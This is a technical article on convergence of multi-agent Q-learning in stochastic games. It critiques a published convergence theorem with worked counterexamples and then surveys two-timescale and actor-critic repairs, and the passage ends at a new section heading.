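According to Theorem 3.1, if rewards are bounded and the step sizes meet the usual conditions, both tables converge with probability 1, and their limits solve the marginal equations together with some pair of limiting policies. By Proposition 3.1, any such solution is a Nash equilibrium, even for players who see everything. The claim about the policies is weaker, because they need only approach the limiting pair along some infinite subsequence of rounds and may be far from it in other rounds.

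Even so, the claim in Theorem 3.1 goes far beyond earlier results, since it covers every payoff structure and any finite number of states. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (2017) notes that for learners who evaluate their actions independently, convergence to Nash equilibria was known only for two-player zero-sum games and some two-player games with a common payoff. Those results concern one-round games played repeatedly.

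### The proof in outline

Lemma 3.1 is only about the tables. Medhin and colleagues show that the entries stay bounded, so each update changes an entry by at most a constant times the step size. The squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, so the squares of the changes do too. From this they conclude that both tables converge.

The lemma's second part concerns the policies. Each is a finite list of probabilities, so any infinite sequence of them has a convergent subsequence. If the tables converge, the limit of any such subsequence is greedy for the limiting tables.

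Lemma 3.2 compares player 1's table with a reference table that exists only in the proof. The reference table is updated once per round by applying the Bellman operation with player 2's current policy. According to the lemma, the difference between the two tables goes to zero. Its proof uses the theorem of Jaakkola and colleagues.

The proof of Theorem 3.1 then checks that the limiting tables solve the marginal equations. The error in those equations is at most the sum of three kinds of terms: the distance from the current table to its limit, the distance from the current table to the reference table, and a constant times the distance from player 2's current policy to its limit. The first goes to zero by Lemma 3.1, the second goes to zero by Lemma 3.2, and the third goes to zero along the subsequence. Since the error does not depend on the round, it must be zero.

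This last step is correct if both lemmas hold. The second part of Lemma 3.1 is correct if the first part is. The printed bound in Lemma 3.1 has a wrong sign and uses the other player's policy instead of the learner's, but neither error affects the argument.

### Small changes can add up

The inference in Lemma 3.1 fails because a sequence can oscillate forever even if the squares of its changes have a finite sum. For example, sin(ln t) changes by at most 1/t from round t to round t + 1, and the sum of 1/t² is finite. It still oscillates between 1 and −1 forever because ln t grows without limit. Each swing from one extreme to the other takes about 22 times as many rounds as had passed when it began.

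Similarly, a sum of pure noise, where each change has expected value zero whatever happened before, converges with probability 1 if the variances have a finite sum. For example, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, but the series converges with probability 1 if a fair coin decides the sign of each term. In Q-learning the expected change is usually not zero, because it is the correction that moves an entry towards its target. The square-sum argument therefore covers the noise w in the proof of Jaakkola and colleagues, but not the drift d, which they control with the contraction.

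The argument uses no property of the game except that rewards are bounded, so it would also prove convergence in cases where the Q-values don't converge. For example, an entry could receive a reward of 1 until it reaches 0.5, then −1 until it falls to −0.5, and keep alternating this way. With suitable step sizes, every premise of the argument holds, but the entry never converges. An opponent who keeps adapting can produce such a sequence of rewards.

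### A reference table that moves

The theorem of Jaakkola and colleagues measures errors from a fixed target, and a game with several equilibria does not supply one. Medhin and colleagues try to avoid the problem by measuring player 1's error from the reference table g, whose entries change in every round:

new g(s, a) = r̄1(s, a) + γ Σ p̄1(s′ | s, a) max g(s′, b).

Here r̄1 and p̄1 are the average reward and transition probabilities under player 2's current policy. Let D = q1 − g. Medhin and colleagues write that D follows the theorem's process,

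new D(s, a) = (1 − α) D(s, a) + α w,

where w is player 1's sample minus the new reference entry. They then check conditions 3 and 4. The expected value of w is at most γ max |D| in size, and its variance grows no faster than the theorem allows. Both checks are correct.

The equation for D is wrong, however. The left side measures the error from the new reference table, and the first term on the right measures it from the old one. Subtracting new g(s, a) from both sides of the learning rule gives

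new D(s, a) = (1 − α) D(s, a) + α w + (1 − α) [ old g(s, a) − new g(s, a) ].

The step size does not shrink the last term. If the player does not update an entry in a given round, α is zero for that entry, so the printed equation leaves the error unchanged even though the reference entry may have changed.

If player 2's policy is fixed, the extra term is harmless. The largest change in g then shrinks by at least the factor γ each round, so the changes have a finite sum. Lemma 3.2 is true in that case, but it only repeats the single-player result.

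The extra term is large when player 2 switches actions. In matching pennies with one state and γ = 0.5, player 1 receives 1 if the two actions match and −1 if they differ, and player 2 receives the opposite. If player 2 keeps choosing action 1, the reference table approaches 2 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. After a switch, it becomes 0 and 2 in a single round, while player 1's table, with a step size of 2/t, moves by an amount proportional to 1/t. Dividing the jump by the step size gives the equivalent bias in the sample, which is about 300 at round 300 and grows in proportion to t. The extension by Singh and colleagues allows a bias only if it goes to zero.

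Jaakkola and colleagues show in the same memo how to handle a leftover term properly. They first prove that TD(λ), a method for predicting future costs under a fixed policy, converges when it updates its predictions only at the end of each sequence of steps. For the version that updates after every step, they prove that the expected size of the discrepancy between the two versions is at most Cₙ times the largest error, where Cₙ goes to zero because the step sizes do. The contraction factor for the whole process is then γ′ + Cₙ for some γ′ below 1, so it eventually stays below 1. Lemma 3.2 has no such bound, and the matching-pennies jump shows that none exists while player 2 keeps switching.

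### Greedy players may stop exploring

The step-size conditions require every entry to be updated infinitely often. The learning rule does not ensure this, because a greedy player never tries an action that looks worse.

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.5, and each starts with Q-values of 0 for cooperating and −6 for defecting, where −6 is the value of mutual defection forever. Both cooperate. Their Q-values for cooperating fall towards −1/(1 − 0.5) = −2 but stay above −6, so neither player ever defects. The tables and policies converge, but not to an equilibrium, because a player who always defected against an opponent who always cooperates would receive 0 instead of −2.

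Low exploration can have a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) analyses two Q-learners who can cooperate or defect and who choose at random with a small fixed probability ε. It tracks the average motion of their Q-tables separately in each region where the greedy actions stay the same. Under one of its assumptions, this motion converges from every start, but if ε is below a threshold, the limit depends on which of two regions the starting tables are in.

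The theorem's assumptions formally exclude the run with permanent cooperation, because the entry for defecting receives no updates. But the assumptions are too restrictive. For every entry to receive infinitely many updates, a greedy player must take every action infinitely often in every state, so each action must have the highest entry infinitely often. If the tables also converge, all entries in a state must have the same limit.

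At the meeting in the running example, this leaves only the mixed equilibrium, because each player's two entries differ at both pure equilibria. In the one-state Prisoner's Dilemma it leaves no equilibrium, because defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the opponent's policy. Taken literally, the assumptions and conclusion of Theorem 3.1 cannot both hold in that game.

Occasional random actions would remove this conflict, but the theorem would still be false, because play can cycle even when every entry receives enough updates.

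### A cycle in matching pennies

This counterexample is not from a published paper, so the arithmetic is shown in full. It uses matching pennies with one state and γ = 0.5. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/2, and each player's value is 0.

It helps to rescale the tables. Let u = (1 − γ)q, which is the average reward per round that an entry q represents. A greedy player always updates its own largest entry, so the largest entry in the next state, which is the same state, is the entry being updated. The learning rule becomes

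new u = old u + α(1 − γ)(r − old u).

With α = 2/t in round t, the factor α(1 − γ) equals 1/t. While the reward r stays the same, each round therefore multiplies the distance between u and r by 1 − 1/t = (t − 1)/t. Successive factors cancel, so from the end of round T to the end of round T′ the distance shrinks to T/T′ of its size. For example, it falls to a third when the number of rounds triples.

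Suppose that after round 100 player 1 has the values (−0.5, −0.5) for its two actions and plays action 1, while player 2 has (0.5, −0.5) and so also plays action 1. When a player's two values become exactly equal, it switches to its other action, which is also a greedy choice.

| Rounds | Actions of players 1 and 2 | Rewards | Player 1's values at the end | Player 2's values at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
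| 101–300 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| 301–900 | 1, 2 | −1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| 901–2,700 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| 2,701–8,100 | 2, 1 | −1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |

In the first leg, player 2 loses every round with action 1. Its value for that action falls from 1.5 above the reward of −1 to 0.5 above it, so after round 300 the value is −0.5 and ties with its value for action 2. Player 1 wins these rounds with action 1, and its value for that action rises from 1.5 below the reward of 1 to 0.5 below it, ending at 0.5. Player 2 then switches to action 2, player 1 starts to lose, and the second leg repeats the first with the roles exchanged.

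After round 8,100 all four values are back where they started, and the number of rounds has grown by a factor of 3⁴ = 81. The next two cycles end after rounds 656,100 and 53,144,100. The active values swing between −0.5 and 0.5 forever, so the original q-entries swing between −1 and 1 and never settle at 0, their equilibrium value.

The step-size conditions hold. Player 1 updates its entry for action 1 from round 101 to round 900, and the step sizes over those rounds add up to about 2 ln 9 ≈ 4.4. Each later cycle adds about the same amount, so the sum is infinite, as it is for the other three entries. The squares of the steps after round 100 add up to less than 0.04. The rewards are bounded, and the game has one state and two actions per player.

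The cycle contradicts both lemmas and the theorem. The tables do not converge, contrary to Lemma 3.1. Whatever player 2 does, one of player 1's actions earns 1 against it, so the largest entry of the reference table approaches 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Player 1's own entries never exceed 1, so the difference between the two tables stays at about 1 or more instead of vanishing as Lemma 3.2 requires. The players use pure policies in every round, so every limit of a subsequence of policies is also a pair of pure policies. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so none of these limits is an equilibrium, contrary to the theorem.

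At any moment, the losing player could raise its value from −2 to 2 by switching, and this potential gain of 4 never shrinks.

Other discount factors and step sizes give slower cycles. With steps of 1/t, a leg multiplies the number of rounds by about 9 instead of 3 when γ = 0.5, and by about 59,049 when γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9, a leg that began after round 100 would last until about round 5.9 million, so on a plot of a few thousand rounds the tables would look as if they had converged.

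### Late switches

The exact return to the starting values depends on players switching at an exact tie. If a player instead keeps its old action until the other action is strictly better, player 2 switches after round 301, when its value for action 1 has fallen to about −0.5017. That value then stays fixed until player 2 uses action 1 again.

The corrections for these delays total less than 0.003. One extra losing round at round t lowers a value of −0.5 by 0.5/t, and lowers a value already below −0.5 by less. The first correction is about 0.0017, and each later one is about a third of the one before because each leg multiplies the number of rounds by nearly 3.

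A finite sum is enough only if later legs do not amplify earlier errors. They don't. If the losing player begins a leg with its active value at x and stops at −b, while the winning player's new action starts at −a, then the winner's value at the end of the leg is

1 − (1 + a)(1 − b)/(1 + x).

With a and b near 0.5, a small error in x produces an error about a third as large in the next peak. Errors in the resting values a and b persist but do not grow. The peaks therefore stay within 0.01 of 0.5, and the cycle continues.

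The same holds with a little exploration. Suppose each player chooses at random with probability 1/t in round t, a rate that Singh and colleagues showed is sufficient for a single player. A non-greedy action then occurs with probability at most 1/t and disturbs any one value by at most 2.5/t. If the cycle starts at round 10,000, the expected total disturbance to any value is at most 0.00025, so the swings almost certainly continue. The exploratory actions are too rare, and their steps too small, for a player to learn what its unused action is currently worth.

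### Which starting tables cycle

No tie-breaking rule prevents the failure in every case. With γ = 0.5, a step size of 2/t and no exploration, the tables never converge if all four values of u start strictly between −1 and 1 and each player's lower value starts below 0.

To see why, suppose they did converge. First, a player's lower value never rises, because only the higher value changes, and if that falls below the other one, it becomes the new lower value.

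Second, neither player can keep the same action forever. If one did, the opponent would settle on the action that beats it, and the losing player's active value would fall towards −1 until it dropped below that player's other value, which is above −1. Both players therefore switch infinitely often, so each player's two values converge to the same limit, which is below 0.

Third, the two rewards always add up to zero. If x1 and x2 are the players' active values in round t, the sum of all four values changes in that round by

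(r1 − x1)/t + (r2 − x2)/t = −(x1 + x2)/t.

If x1 + x2 approached a negative number, these changes would add up to infinity, and the tables could not converge. In a zero-sum game, the two players cannot both go on believing that they lose on average.

In the borderline case, the lower values start at 0. Suppose player 1 starts after round 100 with (0, 0) and player 2 with (0.5, 0), and both switch at exact ties. The formula for the next peak becomes x/(1 + x), so the peaks are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, and the tables converge to 0, the correct value. Every leg lasts exactly 50 rounds, and each player uses each action half the time in the long run.

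But the policies still move through the same four pure pairs forever, and in each pair one player would gain by switching. According to Theorem 3.1, some subsequence of policies converges to an equilibrium. That is false here, even though the tables behave as claimed. The convergence of the tables also depends on how ties are broken. If each player keeps its old action at a tie, both lower values drop below 0 after the first two switches, and by the argument above the tables never converge.

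### The comparison with fictitious play

Fictitious play also fails to settle on an action in matching pennies, which Garrido-Merchán uses as an example of play that never settles. *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms* (2015) reports a simulation in which the players always choose pure actions, in cycles that keep getting longer. Their payoffs also cycle around the value of the game.

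In every two-player zero-sum game, the frequencies with which fictitious players use each action converge to an equilibrium, even when play itself cycles. In the cycle above, the frequencies do not converge. By the time each leg ends, it accounts for two thirds of all the rounds played so far, and in the long run the share of rounds in which player 1 has chosen action 1 swings between 90 and 10 per cent.

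A player using fictitious play updates its estimates for both of its actions in every round, whereas a player with a marginal table updates only the estimate for the action it takes. If player 1 stops playing action 1 when its estimate is −0.5, the estimate stays at −0.5 even as player 2 changes its behaviour. Player 1 tries action 1 again only when its estimate for action 2 has fallen just as low, and by then action 1 has been the winning choice for thousands of rounds.

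Abrupt greedy switches are the other factor. In *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, Wunder, Littman and Babes treat these switches as discontinuities and use methods from dynamical systems, because the usual analysis of single-agent Q-learning fails with several learners. Smoothed best responses remove the discontinuities. According to Ozdaglar and colleagues, Leslie and Collins proved in 2005 that a form of individual Q-learning converges in repeated zero-sum games, such as matching pennies, when both players use smoothed best responses.

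### What survives

Proposition 3.1 does not depend on the faulty lemmas, so any solution of the marginal equations is still a Nash equilibrium. Anyone who runs the algorithm can therefore check the final tables and policies against these equations without relying on Theorem 3.1.

A weaker convergence statement is also true. Suppose the players' exploration rates fall to zero, but slowly enough that every entry's step sizes sum to infinity, and suppose their greedy actions stop changing after some round. Player 2's behaviour then approaches a fixed policy, and the remaining difference gives player 1's updates a bias that fades to zero, which the theorem of Singh and colleagues allows. Player 1's table therefore converges to the correct values against that policy, and player 2's does the same. Since the greedy actions are also greedy for the limiting tables, the result is a solution and so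 a Nash equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma run, this rules out permanent mutual cooperation. With enough exploration, the entry for defecting would rise towards 0 + 0.5 × (−2) = −1, above the −2 for cooperating, and the players would switch.

This version assumes that behaviour settles, which is the hard part of proving Theorem 3.1. It also covers only pure equilibria, so it does not apply to matching pennies. Where a game has both pure and mixed equilibria, as at the meeting, it covers runs that end with both players choosing left or both choosing right, but it does not show that a run will end that way.

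Medhin and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction or a reply to criticism. Papanicolaou's publication list at NC State University still has the 2023 paper under preprints, with no journal version, though the newest item on the list dates from 2024. Papanicolaou's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) also omits the paper, but this is weak evidence because it includes only five selected publications. NC State University's profile page *Negash Medhin* lists publications up to 2024 and no later version of the paper.

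## Repair by learning at two speeds

In the matching-pennies cycle, each player switched abruptly between actions and kept an outdated estimate for the action it was not using. Both faults arise even in one-state games, where Leslie and Collins dealt with them in 2005. With several states, the stage games also change during learning, because their payoffs include the value of the next state. Later methods handle this by giving the state values a much smaller step size, so the values hardly change while the players learn to respond to each other.

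### Smoothed best responses

A greedy player jumps from one action to another when two entries cross. A smoothed best response changes gradually instead. Given the entries q(a) in one state, the player picks the probabilities μ(a) that maximise

Σ μ(a) q(a) + τ H(μ),

where H(μ) = −Σ μ(a) ln μ(a) is the entropy, which is largest when the player chooses all actions equally often. The temperature τ > 0 sets how much the entropy counts. The solution is Boltzmann exploration, with probabilities proportional to exp(q(a)/τ). With entries of 1 and 0, the player takes the better action 73 per cent of the time at τ = 1, 88 per cent at τ = 0.5 and more than 99.99 per cent at τ = 0.1.

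Smoothing reduces the player's payoff only slightly when τ is small. With m actions the entropy lies between 0 and ln m, so the player earns at most τ ln m less than with an exact best reply. For two actions and τ = 0.1, the loss is at most about 0.07.

If each player's policy is a smoothed best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash distribution. It is usually close to a Nash equilibrium when τ is small, but not identical to one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier and τ = 1, each player cooperates 13 per cent of the time in the Nash distribution, although defecting always gives a higher payoff. At τ = 0.2, each cooperates about once in 22,000 rounds.

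*Individual Q-learning in normal form games* (Leslie and Collins, 2005) shows that players who choose actions by their estimated values cannot in general play a Nash equilibrium, but can reach a Nash distribution if they use smoothed best responses. For example, at the mixed equilibrium of the meeting, player 1's entries are tied, yet it must choose left with probability 2/3. A smoothed player chooses left with that probability when left's entry exceeds right's by a small gap, τ ln 2, which makes left twice as likely as right.

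### Individual Q-learning

Leslie and Collins's rule, individual Q-learning, is for one game that the same players repeat. Each player keeps one entry for each of its own actions. After playing a, which it does with probability π(a), and receiving r, it sets

new q(a) = old q(a) + (α/π(a)) [ r − old q(a) ].

The player makes this update with probability π(a), which cancels the division on average. Every entry's expected change is therefore α times its expected error, however often the player uses the action. The entry for a rarely used action is updated as fast as the others on average, as it would be in fictitious play. The drawback is noise, because the entry for an action that the player takes 1 per cent of the time is updated with a step size of 100α.

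Matching pennies shows why this works. Let x be player 1's entry for action 1 minus its entry for action 2, and let y be the same difference for player 2. If player 2 chooses action 1 with probability p, player 1's average rewards are 2p − 1 and 1 − 2p, which differ by 4p − 2. For a smoothed player 2 this equals 2 tanh(y/2τ), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. The average motion of the two differences is therefore

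dx/dt = 2 tanh(y/2τ) − x,

dy/dt = −2 tanh(x/2τ) − y.

Now take the function L = ln cosh(x/2τ) + ln cosh(y/2τ). It is zero when x = y = 0 and positive everywhere else, and the derivative of ln cosh is tanh. Along any solution,

dL/dt = −[ x tanh(x/2τ) + y tanh(y/2τ) ] / 2τ,

which is negative unless x and y are both zero. The two products of tanh terms have cancelled, because one player's gain is the other's loss. A function like L, which keeps falling until the system reaches its target, is called a Lyapunov function. Its existence shows that every solution approaches x = y = 0, where both players choose each action half the time. The solutions spiral inwards. Near the centre, the distance shrinks by a factor of e in each unit of time while the point turns through 1/τ radians, or about one and a half turns at τ = 0.1.

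Leslie and Collins prove that the players' policies converge with probability 1 to a Nash distribution in every two-player zero-sum game and every two-player partnership game (one in which both players receive the same reward).

### A slow value for each state

*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* extends individual Q-learning to several states. Each player keeps a marginal table q(s, a) and, separately, one estimated value v(s) per state. It also counts its visits to each state. Suppose a player has just taken action a in state s, with probability π(a | s), and received r. It then does the following:

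1. It observes the next state s′ and updates the entry it has just used: new q(s, a) = old q(s, a) + min(1, α/π(a | s)) [ r + γ v(s′) − old q(s, a) ].
2. It chooses its action in s′ from the smoothed best response to its entries there.
3. It moves the value of s′ a small step towards the average entry: new v(s′) = old v(s′) + β [ Σ π(b | s′) q(s′, b) − old v(s′) ].

The temperature and both step sizes depend on how often the player has visited the state. Suppose the entries for a state's two actions are 1 and 0, with τ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and β = 0.02. The player takes the better action 88 per cent of the time. The step is 0.11 when it takes that action and 0.84 when it takes the other. In both cases, v moves 2 per cent of the way towards 0.88.

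Ordinary Q-learning uses the largest entry in the next state's table in each sample, so a sudden change in one state's table immediately affects the samples for other states. With two learning speeds, the sample instead uses v(s′), which changes by at most a constant times β at each visit. As noted for moving targets, a movement of size m is equivalent to a bias of m/α in the samples, so the bias is at most a constant times β/α. With α = c^(−0.6) and β = 1/c at the c-th visit, β/α is 0.06 after 1,000 visits and 0.004 after a million. With α = c^(−0.9), as in the paper's simulations, it is still 0.25 after a million.

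To use this rule, a player needs only partial information and a bound on the rewards, so that its first estimates start in the right range. The player does not need to know that the game is zero-sum.

### Why it converges in zero-sum games

The proof begins by freezing both players' values. The frozen values v1 and v2 determine a joint table for each player, Q1 and Q2, and so a fixed stage game in each state. Neither player ever computes these joint tables, which exist only in the proof. On average, the marginal entries in that state follow

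dq1/dt = Q1 π2 − q1 and dq2/dt = Q2 π1 − q2,

where Q1 π2 is player 1's joint table averaged over player 2's current policy, and each policy is the smoothed best response to that player's own entries.

The argument for individual Q-learning would carry over if the two joint tables, Q1 and Q2, summed to zero. But each player keeps its own values, and v1 and v2 need not sum to zero, so the stage game may be only approximately zero-sum. The proof measures the deviation from zero-sum by ζ, the sum of the largest absolute entry of Q1 + Q2 and τ times the logarithm of the number of joint actions.

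Marginal entries can also be impossible. If player 1's entries in matching pennies are both 1, no policy of player 2 could have produced them, since both actions cannot win all the time. The proof therefore introduces p1 and p2, the running averages of the players' smoothed best responses, and uses the Lyapunov function

V = max(0, W1 + W2 − λζ) + |q1 − Q1 p2|² + |q2 − Q2 p1|².

Here Wi is the largest value over μ of player i's smoothed objective, Σ μ(a) qi(a) + τ H(μ), and λ is a constant slightly above 1. In a zero-sum game without smoothing, once the entries match the averages, W1 + W2 is the total the two players could gain by deviating from p1 and p2. This total is zero only at an equilibrium. V falls to zero along every solution, so in the limit the entries are consistent with an actual policy of the other player, and W1 + W2 is at most λζ.

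The rewards cancel in Q1 + Q2, so its entries are at most γ times the largest |v1 + v2|. The target for v1 + v2 is therefore at most λγ times the largest |v1 + v2|, plus a term proportional to τ. If λ is below 1/γ, then λγ is below 1, and v1 + v2 approaches zero by the shrinking-bounds argument, up to an error from the smoothing. For γ = 0.9, any λ between 1 and 1.11 works.

The stage games therefore become zero-sum on their own. Each player's value moves towards the minimax value of its own stage game, with an error that is small when τ is small. The rest of the proof uses Shapley's contraction, as the proof for minimax-Q does. An error of c in the targets leaves an error of at most c/(1 − γ) in the values.

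### What the theorem requires and guarantees

Both players must follow the rule, and step sizes of c^(−a) and c^(−b) with 1/2 < a < b ≤ 1 are sufficient. The theorem has two versions, which differ in whether the smoothing ever disappears.

| | Temperature settles at ε > 0 | Temperature falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching one state from another | Possible under some sequence of actions | Possible within a fixed number of rounds, whatever the players do |
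| Values | End within a constant times ε of the equilibrium values | Converge to the equilibrium values |
| Averaged policies | End at an approximate equilibrium | Approach an equilibrium |

If play returns to the start after each game ends, the example game has the reachability property in the left column. It lacks the one in the right column because the players never meet if player 1 always stays.

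The last row concerns an average of past policies, weighted by the step sizes. The theorem does not guarantee anything about the policy a player uses in any given round. If the opponent has settled on a fixed policy that uses every action, the theorem also guarantees that the player's values and averaged policy approach those of a best reply. Minimax-Q does not learn a best reply in this case.

The temperature has to fall extremely slowly. At temperature τ, an action's probability can be as small as about exp(−2D/τ), where D is the largest possible value of a state, and the squares of the steps α/π must still have a finite sum. For the exact result, the paper uses a logarithmic schedule. In its simulated game, with rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.6, the temperature starts at 0.07 and is still 0.066 after a million visits to a state. Halving it would take about 10^98 visits. In practice, then, the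 fixed-temperature result is the relevant one. With a final temperature of 0.0002, the same game has an error bound of about 0.007 on the values, but by the proof's worst-case estimate, it could take more than 10^12,000 visits before the steps stay below their cap of 1.

### How many rounds it takes

In 2023, Chen and co-authors gave the first bounds on the number of samples needed by a related rule in zero-sum stochastic games. According to *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, the players update their values only at the end of each inner loop of learning, so the stage games stay fixed during the loop. Reaching an accuracy of δ takes on the order of 1/δ² samples, up to a bias from the smoothing that more data does not remove.

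A 2024 analysis bounded the error of the policies in use at the end of learning. For zero-sum games with one state, reaching a Nash distribution to accuracy δ takes at most on the order of 1/δ samples, while reaching a Nash equilibrium takes at most on the order of 1/δ^8. Halving δ therefore doubles the first bound and multiplies the second by 256. The bound for reaching a Nash equilibrium in stochastic games is also of order 1/δ^8. The actual number of samples needed may be lower than these upper bounds, but anyone claiming fast convergence should always specify which of the two targets they mean.

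### Identical-interest games

The 2026 method by Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin adds a third speed. Each player has a fast marginal table, updated with steps α/π as above, a stored policy that changes more slowly, and state values that change slowest of all. The stored policy is called the actor, and the marginal table and state values are called critics. After each round, the policy in every state moves a small step towards one that chooses at random with probability ε and otherwise plays the greedy reply to the marginal table.

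The stored policy is itself an average of past replies, as in decentralised Q-learning, but here the players actually use it. The guarantee is therefore about their current behaviour. In two-player zero-sum games and in identical-interest games with any number of players, the exploitability (the most that any player could gain by switching to a best response) eventually stays within

2εR/(1 − γ)²

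of zero, with probability 1, where R is the largest average reward in size. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01 this is 0.08 for γ = 0.5. For γ = 0.9 it is 2, which is a lot when no value can exceed 10, and the players would need ε = 0.0001 to bring it down to 0.02.

Identical-interest games need a different proof, because the contraction may fail there. The proof shows instead that the values almost never fall. When a player moves its policy towards the greedy reply, its expected payoff according to its own table rises, and since the rewards are shared, so does the other player's. Random noise and outdated tables can lower the values, but the total decrease still to come shrinks to zero. Since the values are also bounded, they must converge.

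This argument depends on the greedy reply, because a smoothed best response gives up some payoff for entropy, so moving towards it can lower the payoff. The tables must also update fast enough to track the policies. If the step sizes in round k are k^(−a) for the tables and k^(−b) for the policies, the theorem requires b ≥ 1.5a and a + b > 1.5. For example, a = 0.6 and b = 0.95 satisfy both. The values use steps of 1/k.

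Covering both classes requires the strong assumption that every state can be reached from every other in a single round, whatever the players do. The example game fails this assumption even if play restarts. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics* only outlines the zero-sum proof and relies on earlier work for the rest. One identity in the outline omits a term, ε² times the average entry of the joint table. The conclusion still holds because the operation remains a contraction with factor γ when the term is restored.

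### Shapley's game

Neither class covers general-sum games, where learning can fail to converge even with one state. Leslie and Collins (2003), in *Convergent multiple-timescales reinforcement learning algorithms in normal form games*, point to Shapley's variant of rock-paper-scissors as a simple game in which their rules and most other adaptive processes do not converge. The winner receives 1 and the loser 0, and both receive 0 for a tie. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time.

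Suppose player 1 plays rock and player 2 plays scissors. Player 2 does better with paper, so it switches. Player 1 then switches to scissors, player 2 to rock, player 1 to paper, player 2 to scissors and player 1 to rock, which returns them to where they began. They never tie during this cycle, so together they receive 1 in every round. At the equilibrium they tie a third of the time and together receive only 2/3. In a zero-sum game, the players cannot both do better than the equilibrium, and the Lyapunov functions above rely on this. In this game they can, and cycling gives them higher payoffs than settling at the equilibrium.

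Smoothing helps only if there is a lot of it. Near the equilibrium, a small deviation of size d in one player's entries changes that player's probabilities by d/3τ, and those probabilities become the targets for the other player's entries, shifted by one action. Solving the resulting linear equations gives a growth rate of

−1 + 1/(6τ)

for the fastest-growing deviation. Above τ = 1/6 deviations shrink, and below it they grow. At τ = 0.1 they nearly double in each unit of time. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the loser receives −1, the same calculation gives a rate of −1 at every temperature. The temperature reductions that bring a Nash distribution closer to a Nash equilibrium are therefore what makes learning in Shapley's game unstable.

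Updating the value estimate v more slowly does not help either. The game has only one state, so v adds the same number to all of a player's table entries and leaves its policy unchanged. Updating the values more slowly than the tables holds the stage games fixed, but the players must still be able to learn each fixed game.

Having the two players learn at different speeds does help in this game. In the 2005 paper, Leslie and Collins report that player-dependent learning rates lead to convergence in some games where their basic rule fails. If player 2 learns so fast that its entries always match player 1's current policy, the growth rate of small deviations in Shapley's game becomes −1 − 1/(18τ²), which is negative at every temperature. This calculation does not cover large deviations. The players also have to agree in advance on who learns faster, which they cannot do if they don't know about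 each other.

### An actor-critic method for general-sum games

Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, make a much stronger claim, that their method converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium in every finite discounted general-sum game where every combination of policies keeps returning to every state. Here the speeds are reversed, with values changing fast and policies slowly, so each player's values are nearly correct for the current policies.

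The method starts from an optimisation problem whose objective sums, over all players and states, the value v_i(s) minus the average marginal entry under the player's policy. If the sum is zero and no action in any state is worth more than that state's value, the policies are a Nash equilibrium. These two conditions restate the marginal equations.

The online version of the method requires every player to observe every reward. In each round, each player calculates an error for every player j, itself included,

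ej = rj + γ vj(s′) − vj(s),

and moves vj(s) by a small step in that direction. It also keeps a running average ξ(s, a) of the sum of all the players' errors after it takes action a in state s. Finally, it changes the probability of the action it has just taken by

b √π(a | s) |ei| sgn ξ(s, a),

where b is the slower step size and sgn is a continuous version of the sign function. A projection then turns the results back into probabilities. The player's own error determines the size of the change, and the sum of all the errors determines its direction.

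If the policies come to rest, the differential equation implies that every action in use has an average error of zero, provided that the sign function is not zero. At any pair of pure policies, each player's only action in use automatically has an average error of zero, so every such pair is a resting point. To get a Nash equilibrium, one must also show that no unused action is better. In Lemma 5, Prasad and colleagues argue that if player i has a better unused action, its own error for that action is positive, which makes the direction of change positive and the resting point unstable.

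The proof fails at the word "consequently", because the direction depends on the sum of the errors. The following two counterexamples are not from a published paper, so their arithmetic is given here.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose both players cooperate, so that each has a value of −1/(1 − γ). If player 1 defects, its error is 0 + 1 = 1, but player 2's is −5 + 1 = −4. The sum is −3, so player 1 makes defecting less likely. The same holds at other policies, because a player's cooperation raises the total reward by between 1 and 3, whatever the probability that the other player cooperates. From any starting policies that sometimes cooperate, the differential equation leads to permanent mutual cooperation. This resting point is stable, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because each player could do better by defecting.

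In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, the players' rewards add up to zero. If all estimates start at zero, the players' errors also add up to zero in every round, so ξ stays at zero and the policies never change. Two players who begin by always choosing action 1 will do so forever, although one of them loses every round.

Prasad and colleagues recognize that the sign function can create false resting points, but they assume there are none. Their result depends heavily on that assumption, which fails for every pair of policies in zero-sum games. In their simulations, the players also switch at regular intervals to a slightly altered policy, made by adding the same small amount to every action's probability and rescaling, to push learning away from unstable resting points. This does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the false resting point is stable. They report that the method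 reached an equilibrium in all 100 runs of a small one-state game, but such runs cannot repair the lemma.

Once the values are correct for the current policies, minimising the sum in the optimisation problem cannot guide the players towards an equilibrium. Each state's value then equals the average of its marginal entries by definition, so the sum is zero for every pair of policies. Only the requirement that no action is worth more than its state's value separates equilibria from other policies, and the update does not enforce it.

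The lemma's argument works in identical-interest games, where the players' errors are equal, so their sum always has the same sign as each player's own error. To extend it to general-sum games, one would have to show that whenever a player has a better action near a resting point, taking that action also raises the sum of the errors.

Replacing the sum with the player's own error would make the lemma's step correct in every game, but convergence would be lost. In matching pennies, player 1's policy would then change in proportion to player 2's deviation from equilibrium, and player 2's policy would change in proportion to player 1's deviation, with the opposite sign. To first order, policies near the equilibrium would circle it without getting closer.

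## Repair by holding policies fixed

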